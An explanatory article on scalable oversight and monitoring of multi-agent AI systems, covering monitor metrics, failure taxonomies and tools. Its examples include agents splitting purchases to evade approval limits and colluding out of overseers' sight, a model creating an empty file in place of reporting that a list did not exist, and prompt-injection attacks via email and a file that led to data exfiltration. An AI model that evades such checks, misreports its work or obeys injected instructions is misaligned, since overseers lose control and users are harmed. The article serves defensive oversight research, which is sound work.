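# Scalable Oversight of AI Systems by Monitoring Their Interactions

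## What is scalable oversight, and what does monitoring interactions mean?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too abundant, too fast or too difficult for people to check directly. The term also covers the methods researchers have proposed to solve it. One group of these methods, interaction monitoring, means observing what AI systems do over many steps and what they send one another, as well as their final result.

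An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a messaging channel. If a manager must approve the work of a hundred agents, each taking 200 steps a day, and spends ten seconds on each step, one day's work takes about 55 hours to read. The agents could instead stop and ask only before risky steps, which would reduce the reading. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face a stream of permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

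In software, the hundred agents are only a mild exaggeration. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) reports on a team at Amazon Web Services. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). At ten minutes per change, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 625 people a full working day. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, describes a further stage at which hundreds or thousands of agents run and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception" (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The management writer Tom Davenport thinks people lose track much sooner. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) puts the limit at perhaps fewer than ten agents, though this is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement.

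Oversight is under less pressure in other settings. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, consulted Australian industry and found that organisations often run several agents but rarely connect them deliberately, with coding tools as the main exception. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly gave their agents small tasks, so they didn't have to watch live and could check the work fairly easily afterwards.

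Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one in which more than one agent operates and the agents can affect what each other does or knows. They might do this through a message, a structured request or a file that one agent writes and another reads. A hundred agents working on separate tasks are not such a system, and the manager could in principle supervise them one at a time. But once they delegate work to each other, one agent's behaviour depends on another's.

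The manager works from the transcript, the ordered record of one agent's messages, tool calls and results. The transcript also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, if the developer keeps it. The monitor is the person, program with fixed rules or other AI model that reads the transcript and decides whether to raise an alarm.

### Where the problem comes from

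The phrase "scalable oversight" predates agents of this kind. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it among five research problems and illustrated it with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot's owner wants an office that would still please them after a few hours of detailed inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training run, so the designer relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug would pass that check without achieving what the owner wants.

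Their main proposal was to treat inspection as a limited resource. In what they called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the robot learns from all its attempts but sees its true reward on only a few of them. It has to learn which easily obtained signals predict the reward and when they stop doing so. In one version, the robot chooses the attempts for which it sees the reward. The same paper also described the manager's problem in its discussion of safe exploration. A person could check every risky action, but there may be too many actions, or they may come too fast.

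By 2022, the emphasis had moved from the supervisor's time to the supervisor's ability. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. This is hard to study before such systems exist, so they used an experimental design called sandwiching, based on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The researcher picks a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and the experts grade the outcome at the end.

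The first trial was simplified by using an answer key in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that was often wrong. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The other came from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each QuALITY question.

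| Share of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the assistant, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Human experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

So people working with an unreliable model could do better than either the people or the model alone. This result has major limitations, most of which Bowman and colleagues point out themselves. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which no real overseer does. The figures exclude one participant from each of the two groups of five, because those two did better unaided than the assistant did. Overconfidence is a bigger worry for oversight. When the group's vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

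The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) attributes the problem to the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume is the more immediate problem in practice, because the quantity of AI output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before any of it exceeds experts' understanding. The manager of a hundred agents fits this account, since they might understand every transcript if they had time to read it. Current definitions cover both cases. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes the aim as enabling weaker but trustworthy overseers, whether people, smaller models or groups of imperfect evaluators, to supervise stronger systems.

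### Outputs, steps and exchanges

An overseer can look at the final output, the steps of one agent, or the exchanges between agents. An invented example shows how these differ. Three agents prepare a purchase order for forty office chairs. One collects quotes, one checks the budget, and one fills in the form. Company rules require three quotes, and a manager must sign for any purchase above $10,000.

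The final output is the form, which lists forty chairs at $245 each, $9,800 in all, and has three quotes attached. The total is correct and under the limit, so a reviewer who sees only the form approves it.

The form doesn't show where the third quote came from, but the quoting agent's transcript does. The agent opened two suppliers' websites, but the third failed to load. It then copied a price from last year's catalogue and entered it as the third quote.

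Read together, the exchanges show three agents avoiding the signature required for a purchase over the limit. Delivery costs another $600, which brings the purchase to $10,400. The budget agent tells the quoting agent that this is over the limit, and adds that it checks one invoice at a time. The quoting agent asks the supplier to bill delivery separately and passes on both invoices. The form-filling agent submits the invoice for the chairs now and leaves delivery for next week. The budget agent receives a request for $9,800 and approves it. Explaining a rule, requesting itemised bills and filing one invoice before another are all ordinary acts, and no agent did all three.

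Researchers call this kind of coordination collusion when it works against the interests of the people the agents serve. Reid and colleagues use the word, like "planning" and "negotiating", to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without attributing intent to the software. This restriction is sensible here because the chair purchase would look the same if the agents had coordinated by accident.

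Oversight has moved through these objects roughly in order, as Mitchell and colleagues describe. People who supervised older systems checked a single prediction or risk score. Chatbots then produced long answers with no single correct version to compare against, and agents added many intermediate actions. Systems with several agents can also fail because one agent does not share what it knows or ask for what another knows. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, partly because an agent's own report may conceal a failure.

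Exchanges between agents have received less attention. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026) studies them on the grounds that agents coordinate mainly through messages and that repairs made after a failure largely overlook those messages. There can also be many exchanges to monitor. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) counts the possible pairs among n fully connected agents as n(n−1)/2, which gives 15 pairs for 6 agents and 1,225 for 50. The manager's hundred agents could form 4,950 pairs. Most real systems use far fewer links, because agents hand work along a chain or report to a coordinator.

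### Watching, training and blocking

The cleaning robot's problem was a training problem, where feedback changes the model and therefore how it behaves wherever it is used. Monitoring during use leaves the model unchanged and acts on a single run. The two can share a method, since an overseer might score an agent's steps either to train it or to decide whether the current run should continue.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects to monitoring in general because it identifies problems without itself preventing them, and because an AI monitor is exposed to the same risks as the agents it watches. The first objection depends on whether the monitor checks an order before or after it goes out. If the monitor reads the chair transcripts overnight, the order has already gone out and the manager can only cancel it. If the purchasing system holds every order until the monitor has cleared it, the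 same alarm stops the purchase. In Reid and colleagues' terms, the overnight reading is a recovery control, which limits the damage from a failure already under way, while the hold is a prevention control. The hold delays every order, including the harmless ones.

Overman and Bayati's 2026 method shows what prevention without retraining can look like. A strong agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score, U. Weaker overseers score the same actions, and the system adds up how far their scores for each action differ from their scores for a safe default, such as doing nothing. That sum is a penalty, Δ. The system then takes the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where λ sets the degree of caution and changes after every step:

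new λ = old λ + η(loss − α)

Here the loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, α is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate, and η is the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, one harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and one harmless action lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, so the long-run rate of harm settles at or below one in twenty. In tests on software repair tasks, weak overseers restrained a stronger agent that the experimenters had set up to misbehave. The method works only if someone detects whether each action did harm.

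Oversight methods also differ in who decides when a person looks. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while the person chooses whether to trust or oversee. The person can intervene only if the agent has asked. This saves the person's attention but makes safety depend on the agent's willingness to defer. A monitor can read the transcript without the agent asking for oversight.

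### How to score a monitor

Suppose the manager tests a monitor on ten transcripts, five of which contain bad behaviour. The monitor gives each a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The bad ones receive 95, 80, 70, 60 and 30, and the harmless ones 75, 40, 20, 10 and 5.

The manager has to choose a threshold score above which the monitor raises an alarm. At a threshold of 50, the monitor flags four of the five bad transcripts (a true positive rate of 80%) and one of the five harmless ones (a false positive rate of 20%). Lowering the threshold to 25 catches every bad transcript but doubles the false positive rate to 40%. Raising it to 78 removes the false alarms but misses three of the five bad transcripts. A true positive rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

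AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarises the monitor's ranking across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad transcript scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Five bad and five harmless transcripts make 25 pairs. The bad transcripts scoring 95 and 80 outscore all five harmless ones, those scoring 70 and 60 outscore four each, and the one scoring 30 outscores three. The bad transcript therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

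AUROC does not depend on how rare bad behaviour is, and in practice bad behaviour will be much rarer than five in ten. If five of a thousand transcripts were bad, the same monitor at a threshold of 50 would raise about four true alarms and 199 false ones.

### A family of methods

Interaction monitoring is a name for methods from several lines of research that developed largely separately, rather than a single established protocol. Process supervision scores a model's intermediate steps. AI control designs safeguards meant to hold even if the model is trying to defeat them. Engineers of multi-agent systems have contributed tools that show which agents are working, waiting or stuck, and most of what is known about attention and fatigue comes from studies of human operators. A good result in one line of research does not automatically carry over to another. For example, a monitor that spots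 a faulty step in a proof may be of no use on the chair order, where every step looked fine.

The better-known proposals for scalable oversight work differently. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. In recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants through feedback, and the assistants then help them evaluate a stronger AI.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it premature to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step supervision for agents in production. The best results for step-by-step supervision come from mathematics, where each step can be checked, but that is often impossible in open-ended agent work. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier AI company using debate-style scalable oversight protocols in production, though they note that developers have begun to apply control techniques to running agents.

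## What can interactions between agents show that single outputs cannot?

In the chair purchase, three agents avoided a manager's signature through steps that were each ordinary. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, the forerunner of their 2026 report, make the general point that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. A test of one agent covers the inputs its testers thought of. In a group, much of an agent's input comes from other agents, which react to what it does, and each agent has only part of the information. The idea also applies outside AI. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) draws on research into accidents, which can arise from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed.

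The claim can mean that a group of agents may do harm even when every agent behaves properly, or that one agent may make a mistake that the others spread. Better individual agents would leave fewer mistakes to spread, but they wouldn't help in the first case.

### When one organisation runs every agent

Reid and colleagues' 2025 report covers systems in which one organisation configures and deploys all the agents. Its examples are invented, and most of them concern unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones.

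An error cascades when one agent passes on a wrong output and the next accepts it as valid. In one example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent moves workers from other products, and the logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouse space. Only the forecasting agent erred, but the company has committed millions by the time anyone notices. Recorded runs suggest that other agents rarely stop such errors. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs and found none in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source, though some agents re-ran a calculation.

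In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model referred to a 93-person contact list that did not exist. When o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no list. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, while people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist.

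Agents can misunderstand each other even when each uses a word correctly by the standards of its own job. For example, after a blackout, an agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail but cannot yet carry a full load. An agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout.

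Agents built on the same or similar models can share blind spots. For example, five fraud-detection agents adapted from one model might all miss a new scheme because it relies on wording that the model misclassifies. Their agreement would look like strong evidence that the payments are legitimate. Testing any one of them on the new scheme would expose the flaw, so the group adds only false reassurance. Using different models would help, but not fully. The 2026 report cites a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

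In groupthink, which Reid and colleagues call conformity bias, agents adopt one another's views. For example, one agent on a panel planning a product launch argues early for social media, and the others agree and drop trade shows and business partnerships. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) documents a forecasting case in which agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. This supports the group-safety argument more strongly than the fraud example does, because interacting with the group made a correct agent wrong. Hiding the agents' first answers from one another reduces the pressure to conform and gives the overseer a record of what each agent concluded independently.

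Coordination can also fail because agents don't consider what others know or are about to do. For example, a forecasting agent tells two others that demand for retro games consoles will rise by 300%. The inventory agent places huge orders, assuming prices will hold, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250%. Demand collapses as the stock arrives. Either response would have been reasonable alone, but they conflicted because neither agent told the other its plan. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that, in practice, agents with a full directory of their peers often contacted none of them. One legal agent listed an expert's report as "not provided" when a peer it had never contacted had the document.

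The last category in the 2025 report covers agents whose goals partly conflict. An inventory agent keeps ordering extra stock, and a cash-flow agent responds by requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000. The inventory agent then splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Reid and colleagues draw on a wider taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues (2025), which distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The console example is miscoordination, because both agents had the goal of selling the product, and the inventory example is conflict. The chair purchase has the form of collusion. Agents may also hide collusion from anyone reading their messages.

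### When agents answer to different organisations

Reid and colleagues' 2026 report adds two settings. In one, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, as in an online marketplace. In the other, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. Misunderstandings become more likely, because two companies may interpret even a standard form's "deadline" field differently. A false statement from another company's agent may also be a bargaining tactic rather than a mistake. Outsiders can plant hostile instructions that spread from agent to agent. A study of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, recorded 506 such attempts in 72 hours.

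Some of these failures involve no messages. The report cites research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. These were not language models, but sales agents that watch each other's prices could produce the same result. To detect this, an overseer would have to compare all the sellers' prices, but each company normally keeps its own logs.

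Shekkizhar and colleagues tested agents that each had private documents and served a different person or organisation. In one scenario, a client's agent and a vendor's agent settled a dispute over a service failure. Both filed the same figure, $24,000, and the settlement passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential findings about the cause of the failure, and it scored 4 out of 10 for conduct. The outcome checks missed this breach, but an overseer could find it by reading only the vendor agent's transcript and instructions.

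In contract negotiations between agents, an overseer needs both parties' private prices to see whether an agreement left gains unclaimed, meaning that other terms would have made at least one party better off without making the other worse off. Of 175 valid agreements, 73 left such gains unclaimed.

### How often do agents fail together?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 failure modes drawn from a close analysis of 150 transcripts. A language model then helped apply the list to 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent systems. Flaws in system design made up 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents 32.3%, and weak verification of the task 23.5%. Several later studies start from these counts.

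The 32.3% includes some failures that a single transcript would show, such as an agent acting against its own stated reasoning. It also includes agents that withhold information or fail to ask for clarification, which may take two transcripts to see. The figure is therefore not the share of failures that can be found only by reading transcripts together.

Later work has documented more failures without establishing how often they occur. Shekkizhar and colleagues identify 20 failure modes but make no claim about their frequency. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), 220 of 380 runs failed, but that figure depends heavily on how hard the chosen tasks were. The paper's dataset also attributes each failure to one agent and one decisive step. Reid and colleagues argue that some failures have no decisive step, because the harm comes from many actions that were each reasonable. A dataset labeled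 this way will tend to miss or mislabel those failures.

### Could a network be more capable than its members?

The failures so far concern groups that do worse than their members should, but *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns of a group that can do far more than its members. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system able to perform any task that people routinely can. Under the paper's "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, it could first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general on its own. Most safety work assumes instead that AGI would arrive as a single model, which its developer could test before release.

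A group of agents can become more capable than any of its members by dividing up work. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a coordinator assembles the result. Businesses have a reason to build such networks because specialist agents are cheap, and common communication standards make it easier for agents to find and use each other's skills. The group's capabilities could grow gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better coordinator, and tests of the individual agents would not detect the change.

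Tomašev and colleagues want overseers to watch the network of agents. Overseers would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and how often new collaborations produce abilities that no member has alone. They would also map which agents communicate with each other, looking for a stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information and might act as an "intelligence core". A sudden jump in problem-solving would be more worrying if the same agents were also accumulating computing power or other resources. Overseers should keep the exact alarm thresholds hidden, since agents might learn to stay just below them.

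The paper argues that such a network could arise but does not demonstrate one. A single agent with a browser and a code runner can now do every job in the financial example. Cemri and colleagues found that multi-agent systems often gained little over single agents on popular benchmarks, and in Shekkizhar and colleagues' negotiations, teams of four scored lower than teams of two. The hypothesis depends on coordination improving faster than the abilities of individual agents. If the best single agent can do whatever the network can, testing that agent will reveal most of the danger.

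### What cheaper checks catch

An overseer can find many of these faults without reading the agents' messages. Comparing the order for 105,000 units with last year's sales would expose the misread chart and take much less work than reading four transcripts. Cemri and colleagues added a similar check to ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company. Checking the work against the overall task raised ChatDev's success by 15.6%.

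Agents also repair many of their own mistakes. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) searched 1,828 runs for local errors that did not individually decide the outcome, and found at least one in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. Excluding trivial cases, the system corrected or worked around 72% of these errors. In about three quarters of those repairs, the agent that made the error also dealt with it. The most common types were failed tool calls and wrong actions, which are usually visible in a single transcript. More than half of the runs used GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models well behind those of late 2026, so the rates may have changed.

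Simple system designs further reduce the need to read agents' transcripts together. Reid and colleagues found that tightly restricted customer-service systems often run only one agent at a time, with each agent passing its entire context to the next. The last agent's transcript then contains most of what happened.

An output check needs a standard to compare the output with, and it shows little about why a run failed. In the *MAESTRO* (2026) experiments, failed runs often finished without a clear error signal. Three additional AI judges disagreed about what had gone wrong, even when they had both the final answer and the correct one.

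### Faults that need the joint record

The joint record is all the agents' transcripts and the files they share, read together. If we sort the cases by the least evidence needed to expose each one, fairly few require the joint record.

| Case | Least evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Misread sales chart | The order and past sales |
| Confidential disclosure in a settlement | One transcript and that agent's instructions |
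| Split chair purchase | Both invoices, matched by supplier |
| Overpriced consoles | The stock order and the new price |
| "Stable" substation | The announcement and the grid agent's readings |
| Document wrongly reported missing | The report and the other agent's files |
| Contact list that never existed | The chat and the history of the shared file |
| Correct minority view abandoned | The agents' answers before and after discussion |

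The split purchase and the consoles are failures of interaction, but a program can catch them by comparing outputs if its author knows in advance which outputs belong together. Someone who anticipates split invoices can write that rule, but a monitor that reads the joint record might also detect a trick that nobody anticipated. The messages also help show whether the agents arranged the split or it happened by coincidence, which the invoices alone cannot show.

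The last four cases depend on information that one agent had and another lacked, or on how a claim changed as agents passed it on. No final output records this, and a single agent's transcript may show only part of it. But in a group chat, one agent's transcript can include everyone's messages, so the number of transcripts an overseer needs depends on how the agents communicate.

Shared blind spots are not in the table because even a complete joint record may show nothing wrong. The five fraud-detection agents would all have reached the same conclusion for similar reasons. Finding their mistake requires evidence from outside the group, such as a human audit or a fraud that has already been discovered.

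## How does a monitor record, read and act on the interactions of many agents?

A monitor has to take five steps to use a joint record. It records what every agent sends and does, links the records to show who influenced whom, scores them for signs of trouble, combines the scores across agents, and then pauses, corrects or escalates.

In an invented example of what can go wrong, four agents at a bank assess an application for a $900,000 loan. The first agent, the reader, takes the applicant's annual revenue from its accounts but drops the decimal point, reporting $1.8 million as $18 million. The analyst therefore calculates that the loan equals 5% of revenue, when the true share is 50%. The checker is supposed to confirm the figures against the accounts, but it only repeats the division, finds it correct and approves the figures without opening the accounts. The writer then drafts a recommendation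 in favor of the loan.

### Recording the steps and linking them

For each step, the record needs to show which agent acted, what information it had, what it produced and what its tools returned. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* collected all of this by placing a small program between the agents and the language models they run on. The program copied every request and response, and the agents needed no changes. The paper's records also include each agent's instructions and list of tools.

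Many logs keep only the agents' outputs. For the loan, such a log would include the reader agent's figure of $18 million but not the page it read, so the number would not stand out. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, an AI model found the faulty step in 30% of failed runs when it had complete logs, but in only 17% without the inputs and the information about the system. Its accuracy in naming the right agent fell less, from 66% to 54%.

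*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) also proposes logging the time and route of each message and every change to shared memory. Developers have to set up this logging before the agents run, because no later tool can restore what the log left out. For example, *Transect* (2026), a package for analysing long evaluations, recovers the activity of agents and their sub-agents only as far as the original log allows.

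A log in time order doesn't show which agent influenced which. The writer acts after the checker, but it may have taken the revenue figure straight from the reader. A graph can show these links. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents each agent or tool as a node and each message or tool call as an edge, an arrow between nodes. It starts with a graph of every interaction the system permits, then adds the interactions that actually happen.

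*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer graph in which each node is a single step. An arrow joins two steps if the later one used information from the earlier one. For the loan, one arrow would carry "$18 million" from the reader to the analyst, and others would carry "5%" from the analyst to the checker and the writer. A language model infers most of the arrows from the text, so the graph itself may contain mistakes.

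### Scoring messages and transcripts one at a time

The most direct way to read the record is to score each message or transcript separately. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) calls any automatic method for finding patterns in logs a scanner. Some scanners search for fixed phrases, and others ask a language model whether the text shows a particular behaviour.

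Searching for particular phrases is often not enough. Researchers who wanted to know why models had scored unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tests suspected that some had refused to do the work. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because the models worded them in so many ways.

A language model can recognise a refusal in any wording, but it needs a precise definition of what to look for. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, notes that even people find it hard to agree on what counts as sycophancy. Docent, a tool from her organisation Transluce, turns a loose description of a behaviour into a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a transcript shows the behaviour. Experts can then correct the rubric.

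The scanner also needs testing. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends comparing a sample of the results with human labels, and having several people label the sample when the judgement is subjective. AISI helped build Inspect Scout, a free tool that runs scanners over thousands of transcripts. The tool can also handle transcripts from multi-agent systems, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*.

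A scanner that read the loan messages one at a time would probably find nothing wrong, because $18 million is a plausible revenue and the analyst divided correctly. A scanner could catch the error by comparing the reader's message with the accounts in the reader's full transcript. It could also detect from the checker's transcript that the checker approved the figures without opening the accounts.

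The monitor then has to combine the scores. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if any agent's score is high enough. This rule would catch the mistake in the loan, which is visible in the reader's transcript. It would miss the split chair purchase, because each of the three agents did something ordinary and would get a low score. Adding up the scores wouldn't help much either, since three agents doing honest work would reach a similar total. To find the split purchase, the monitor has to combine the transcripts before scoring them.

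### Merging many transcripts into a summary

A single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, according to Transluce. Docent can split the work into stages so that one model doesn't have to read all the transcripts at once. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a database query selects 100 transcripts, and a language model answers the same question about each of them. The model then reads all 100 answers in one further call and groups them. The question might be whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and the groups would be the different causes. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes a version that writes a report and cites the runs behind each claim so that a person can check it.

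This kind of reading can reveal differences that no single transcript would show. Transluce used Docent to investigate why the coding model GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents. The newer model scored lower because it ran out of time more often, at a rate of 49% compared with 29% for the older one, according to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page that features Transluce's work.

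The final call receives only the earlier answers, so it cannot recover anything they omit. Suppose a monitor summarises the three chair transcripts. If the summaries include the supplier and both amounts, $9,800 and $600, the final call can add the amounts and compare the total with the limit. It can't do this if the summaries mention only that the agents asked for separate bills and filed an invoice.

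In the loan case, four summaries might all give the revenue as $18 million, and their agreement could make the figure seem more reliable than it is. Merging summaries from many loans would be more useful, because it could show that the reader often loses decimal points.

### Looking for anomalies in the graph

SentinelAgent analyses both the text of agents' interactions and the pattern they form. Before the agents start work, a language model studies each agent's role and permissions and drafts a list of normal and suspicious behaviour for that agent, which security experts then correct. He et al. considered treating every unexpected route through the interaction graph as a possible attack, but this would have raised too many false alarms.

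While the agents run, the system makes three kinds of check:

- **Nodes:** does each agent or tool keep to its role, for example by using only the tools it is allowed to use?
- **Edges:** does a message contain hidden instructions or other hostile content?
- **Paths:** does a sequence of interactions match a known type of attack, even if each interaction looks harmless?

When a path looks suspicious, the system checks its nodes and edges again and needs less evidence to flag them. If it still finds nothing, it passes the case to a person.

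He et al. tried this on an email assistant in which one agent sorts incoming messages and another answers routine ones. An attacker's email, posing as a notice from a personnel department, asked for a reply and asked the assistant to forward the email to someone else. The sorting agent marked it as low priority, and the answering agent forwarded it, including a link to a malicious website. The agents had followed the same route as for any routine reply, so to detect the attack the monitor also had to recognise the instructions in the email and the unauthorised recipient.

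The other test used Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft. A text file contained a false error message saying that its contents could be seen only by running it as a program. The agent that runs code warned that this might be unsafe, but the user approved it, and the program uploaded a file from the user's computer to an outside server.

SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both tests, which shows that the method can work. But the tests don't show how often it works, because He and colleagues staged the attacks themselves and give no true or false positive rates. They also assume that attackers cannot compromise the monitor.

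The graph of the loan would show a normal route from the reader to the writer, but no edge between the checker and the accounts, because the checker never opened them. A rule that requires this edge before any approval would catch the failure without the monitor having to understand revenue, though it would not identify which figure was wrong.

### Predicting failure from an agent's uncertainty

In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) tried to predict failures early enough to prevent them. They call an agent "rogue" if its errors cause the whole group to fail, whether or not it intends harm.

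Their signal comes from the way a language model writes. At each point, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The researchers looked at these probabilities where an agent named a suspect in a detective game or an amount of fish in a fishing game. One of their measures is entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each option. If an agent gives one suspect a probability of 97% and three others 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. If it gives each of the four 25%, the entropy is 2 bits, which means it is guessing. The researchers also used two other statistics of the same probabilities, varentropy and kurtosis.

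A small classifier, trained on games with known results, estimated the group's chance of success from these measures and the number of turns so far. The system intervened whenever the estimate fell below a set threshold.

The intervention was a reset. In the detective game, where the agents had only exchanged information, they started again from the beginning. In the fishing game, the agents could not put back fish they had caught, so they repeated only their latest discussion, without knowing they had already had it.

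The detective game has two versions. In the version with unequal roles, one agent knows what the culprit looks like, while the other has descriptions of ten suspects and answers questions about them. In the version with equal roles, every agent has descriptions of all 20 suspects and three facts about the culprit. On each turn an agent can share a fact, accuse someone or pass.

In the fishing game, called GovSim, agents catch fish from a shared stock, and whatever remains doubles before the next round, up to the original amount. The group survives if the stock lasts for 12 rounds. The group's efficiency is its total catch as a share of what it could have caught sustainably.

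| Gain in percentage points, one reset allowed | GPT-4o | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective game, unequal roles: success | 6.1 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Detective game, equal roles: success | 4.1 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Fishing game: survival | 0 | not tested | 20.0 |
| Fishing game: efficiency | 6.9 | not tested | −0.6 |

Allowing a second reset raised the average gain from 9.0 to 11.8 points when roles were unequal, but made no difference when they were equal. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from Llama with 14 suspects and two resets, even though the researchers had trained that monitor on games with 10 suspects.

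The fishing results are less certain. Qwen's survival rate rose from 35% to 55%, but that is a difference of only four games out of 20, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. GPT-4o survived every game with or without the monitor.

A reset gives the agents another try, so repetition alone might explain the gains. Barbi and colleagues tested this with Qwen in the game with unequal roles. Resets triggered by their best classifier raised Qwen's success rate from 59.8% to 70.1%, while resets triggered by their worst raised it only to 62.0%, even though games were about equally long with both classifiers. So most of the gain came from resetting at the right moment. Resets also made the detective games 1.4 to 1.9 times as long on average.

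The researchers also examined 50 of the monitor's interventions. In 48% of them, an agent had shared false information. In 16%, an agent kept asking about the same suspect, in 8% it had lost track of its role, and in 4% it had forgotten something important. They found no clear problem in the remaining 24%.

This method would catch the loan error only if the reader was uncertain, perhaps because the page was blurred and the figure could be either 1.8 or 18. The later agents would show little uncertainty, since they copied a clear figure from their inputs. An agent that misleads others on purpose might not be uncertain at all.

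### Methods borrowed from competition policy

Competition authorities have long had to find collusion among companies whose individual bids look normal. They use statistical screens, which search many prices or bids for patterns that honest competition would rarely produce. Idowu and colleagues describe how electricity market regulators look for prices that bunch together and for generators that hold back capacity at the same time. Screens for public contracts check how bids are spread and whether companies take turns winning.

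Suppose three agents compete for a contract every month, and each is equally likely to win. The chance that they win in strict rotation for 12 months is about 1 in 89,000. No single bid would reveal the rotation, and the agents might never exchange a message. But rotation can also have an innocent cause, such as the latest winner being too busy to bid low. Agents built on the same model may also behave alike without coordinating. A screen for such patterns therefore gives a reason to investigate but does not prove collusion.

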